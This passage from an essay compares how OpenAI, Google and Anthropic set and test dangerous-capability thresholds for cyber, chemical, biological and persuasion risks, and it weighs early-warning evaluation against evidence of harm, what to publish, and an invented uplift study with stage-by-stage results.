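| OpenAI, cyber Tier 3 | New exploits or end-to-end attacks without human help | Anyone who can set a goal | Working exploits for many hardened systems, or new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets |
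| OpenAI, chemical and biological Tier 2 | Help to a given actor | Novices with basic relevant training | A human uplift study |
| OpenAI, chemical and biological Tier 3 | Help to a given actor, or end-to-end automation | Experts, or no human | A study of expert teams, or a test of a fully automated laboratory |
| Google, CBRN | Help to a given actor that adds expected harm | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift studies combined with estimates of attempts and damage |
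| Google, cyber | Help that adds expected harm | Not specified | End-to-end tests combined with estimates of attempts and damage |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Help to a given actor | People with basic technical backgrounds | An uplift study that includes obtaining and deploying |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Replacing the scarce expertise that is the main barrier, from end to end | A well-resourced team | A comparison of expert teams with and without the model |

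The tiers come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Cyber Tier 3 has the same definition as the "Critical" level that OpenAI applied to Astra. A model can meet that definition in either of two ways, one of which requires only preparation, because a model can find flaws and write exploits for them without attacking anyone. OpenAI's published evidence on Astra mostly supports that alternative. In expert-led assessments, the model turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working exploits. OpenAI then had to judge whether this success would extend to the "many" critical systems in its definition.

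*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that a threshold about automation could miss a model that greatly helps human attackers before it automates anything. The current Tier 2 wording could cover such a model, because automation is only one way of removing a bottleneck. But OpenAI's examples for the tier mostly describe automated campaigns, so evaluators may look mainly for automation.

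The thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are closer to harm and harder to test. To show "additional expected harm", Google needs to know how many people would attack and how much damage they would do, both of which cyber risk modellers struggled to estimate. In practice, Google relies on "early warning evaluations", with alert thresholds that a model is meant to reach before it reaches the critical level.

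Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to bottleneck analysis. Its threshold for novel weapons is met if a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic (2026) says it revised this threshold in May to track the danger more closely. The new wording assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier. If the main barrier is instead collecting real-world data or managing a secret programme, as some biology research suggests, the team would still fail even with a model that could replace the specialist.

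Anthropic's decisions rest on less evidence than their wording might suggest. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. MCNAIR points out that Anthropic relied heavily on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts when it found that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, and that only three of those experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

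Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers people who "create/obtain and deploy" them, while OpenAI's covers only people who create them. No ethical study can test deployment, so Anthropic will always have to infer that part.

The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google's thresholds use a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents risk from rising unnoticed through a series of small improvements, but it cannot show how much a new release adds to what attackers already have. Evaluators should report uplift over both a fixed baseline and the tools already available. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) praises Anthropic for considering both in its August assessment.

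The same review finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. The July version of its policy has no threshold for them, although the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its members still lists one. The policy covers only the most catastrophic risks, and a cyberattack may not be severe enough to qualify. But most recorded misuse of Anthropic's models is in this area.

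Influence operations get even less attention. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release is a better way to deal with it. Google has an exploratory threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". This would cover a persuasive chatbot, but probably not a model that writes articles for a fake news site. Neither company has a threshold for reach, which is the usual bottleneck.

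### Early warning or closeness to harm

People who favour measuring preparation argue that it gives companies time to act. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. It confirmed the finding 25 days later. If OpenAI had waited for evidence of harm, the model would already have been in use.

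The case for waiting is that early warnings can be wrong, as the high biology scores before the Active Site trial seem to have been, and that acting on a false alarm can do harm. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security, and biological safeguards can stop scientists from getting answers to ordinary questions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

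Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 models would seriously increase harm. A written test of preparation flags 95 of these, but also 360 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 21% of the flagged models are dangerous, so a flag is weak evidence of harm. But fewer than 1% of the models the test clears are dangerous, so the test is a good way to rule out risk. OpenAI similarly says in its framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

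This advantage disappears once every model gets flagged. That has largely happened in biology, where companies could until recently cite models scoring below experts as evidence of safety, according to the METR article. Improved written tests could restore some of the early warning, but someone has to check them against live or physical results to know what a high score means.

Live measures have limits that more money cannot remove. Researchers cannot release a pathogen, break into a company without permission, or run a deceptive campaign on voters. They can instead use harmless materials, pay defenders to respond on a practice network, or show propaganda to volunteers. Each substitute removes part of what makes a live operation hard, such as the fear of arrest.

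The two sides disagree less if companies separate building safeguards from switching them on. The METR article points out that safeguards can take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to show a problem will start building them too late. A worrying result on a preparation test is enough reason to start. Restrictions that block much legitimate work need stronger evidence, unless a mistake would be catastrophic or the company could not reverse the release.

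### What to publish

A detailed bottleneck finding shows defenders which stage to protect, but it can also help attackers. If a study reports that a model solves every part of a task except one, a malicious group learns which part to hire a person for. A finding that defenders rarely notice a particular stage is equally risky. Even a general claim that an attack has become easy can attract people who had not considered it. Al-Qaeda's leaders said American warnings had this effect.

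How long a finding stays sensitive depends on whether the weakness can be fixed. During OpenAI's new exploit test, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix the flaws and users install the updates, the details can do little harm. Nobody can patch a weakness in human biology, so some biological findings may need to stay restricted indefinitely. OpenAI says nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting.

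Secrecy makes errors harder to catch, and readers who see only a company's conclusion have to take it on trust. Developers also have an interest in how their results look. Gupta and colleagues note that an earlier review of developers' reports found none that met a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

One compromise is to publish the method and give the sensitive details only to selected reviewers. The public version can include the type of actor, the baseline, the number of participants, the broad stage and the uncertainty, none of which helps anyone carry out an attack. Reviewers would also see the exact tasks, the model's answers and the reasons people failed. Anthropic's policy partly follows this approach, with redacted public risk reports and a plan for outside experts to review them. Google says it aims to share relevant information with governments if a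 model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. Such reviews are convincing only if the reviewers are independent of the company and free to disagree with it publicly.

### An example of a complete result

The following study is invented and does not describe any particular kind of attack. Researchers randomly split 120 three-person teams into two groups of 60 teams. Team members have some relevant training but little practical experience. Both groups have the internet, but the baseline group has a year-old AI model and the other group has a new one. All the teams first attempt the whole chain of stages. They then attempt each stage separately, starting from correct work that the researchers supply for the earlier stages.

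| Stage | Baseline success | Success with new model | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 75% | 25 (8 to 40) |
| Execution | 30% | 40% | 10 (−7 to 26) |
| Recovery from a failure | 20% | 35% | 15 (−1 to 30) |
| Whole chain | 5% | 8% | 3 (−7 to 14) |

The researchers could truthfully report that the new model made planning 50% more successful, but this would be misleading about the danger. They would give a fuller picture by reporting that the model clearly helped these teams plan, may have helped them execute the plan and recover from failures, and had an uncertain effect on whether they completed the whole chain. The data are compatible with no effect on completion and with a rise from 5% to almost 20%.

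Execution is the main remaining limit among the stages tested, because 60% of teams with the new model failed at it even with a correct plan. Linking the stages seems to be another limit, because 30% of these teams should have completed the chain if planning and execution were the only obstacles and were independent, but only 8% did. An agent that reliably passed work from one stage to the next might therefore provide more uplift than a better planner.

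The report should also list what the study left out. The teams did not have to obtain anything restricted, hide from anyone or decide whether an attack was worth the risk. The study tested only people with this level of training, and it compared this model only with one a year older. A team that already had the practical skills might benefit much more from the better plans.
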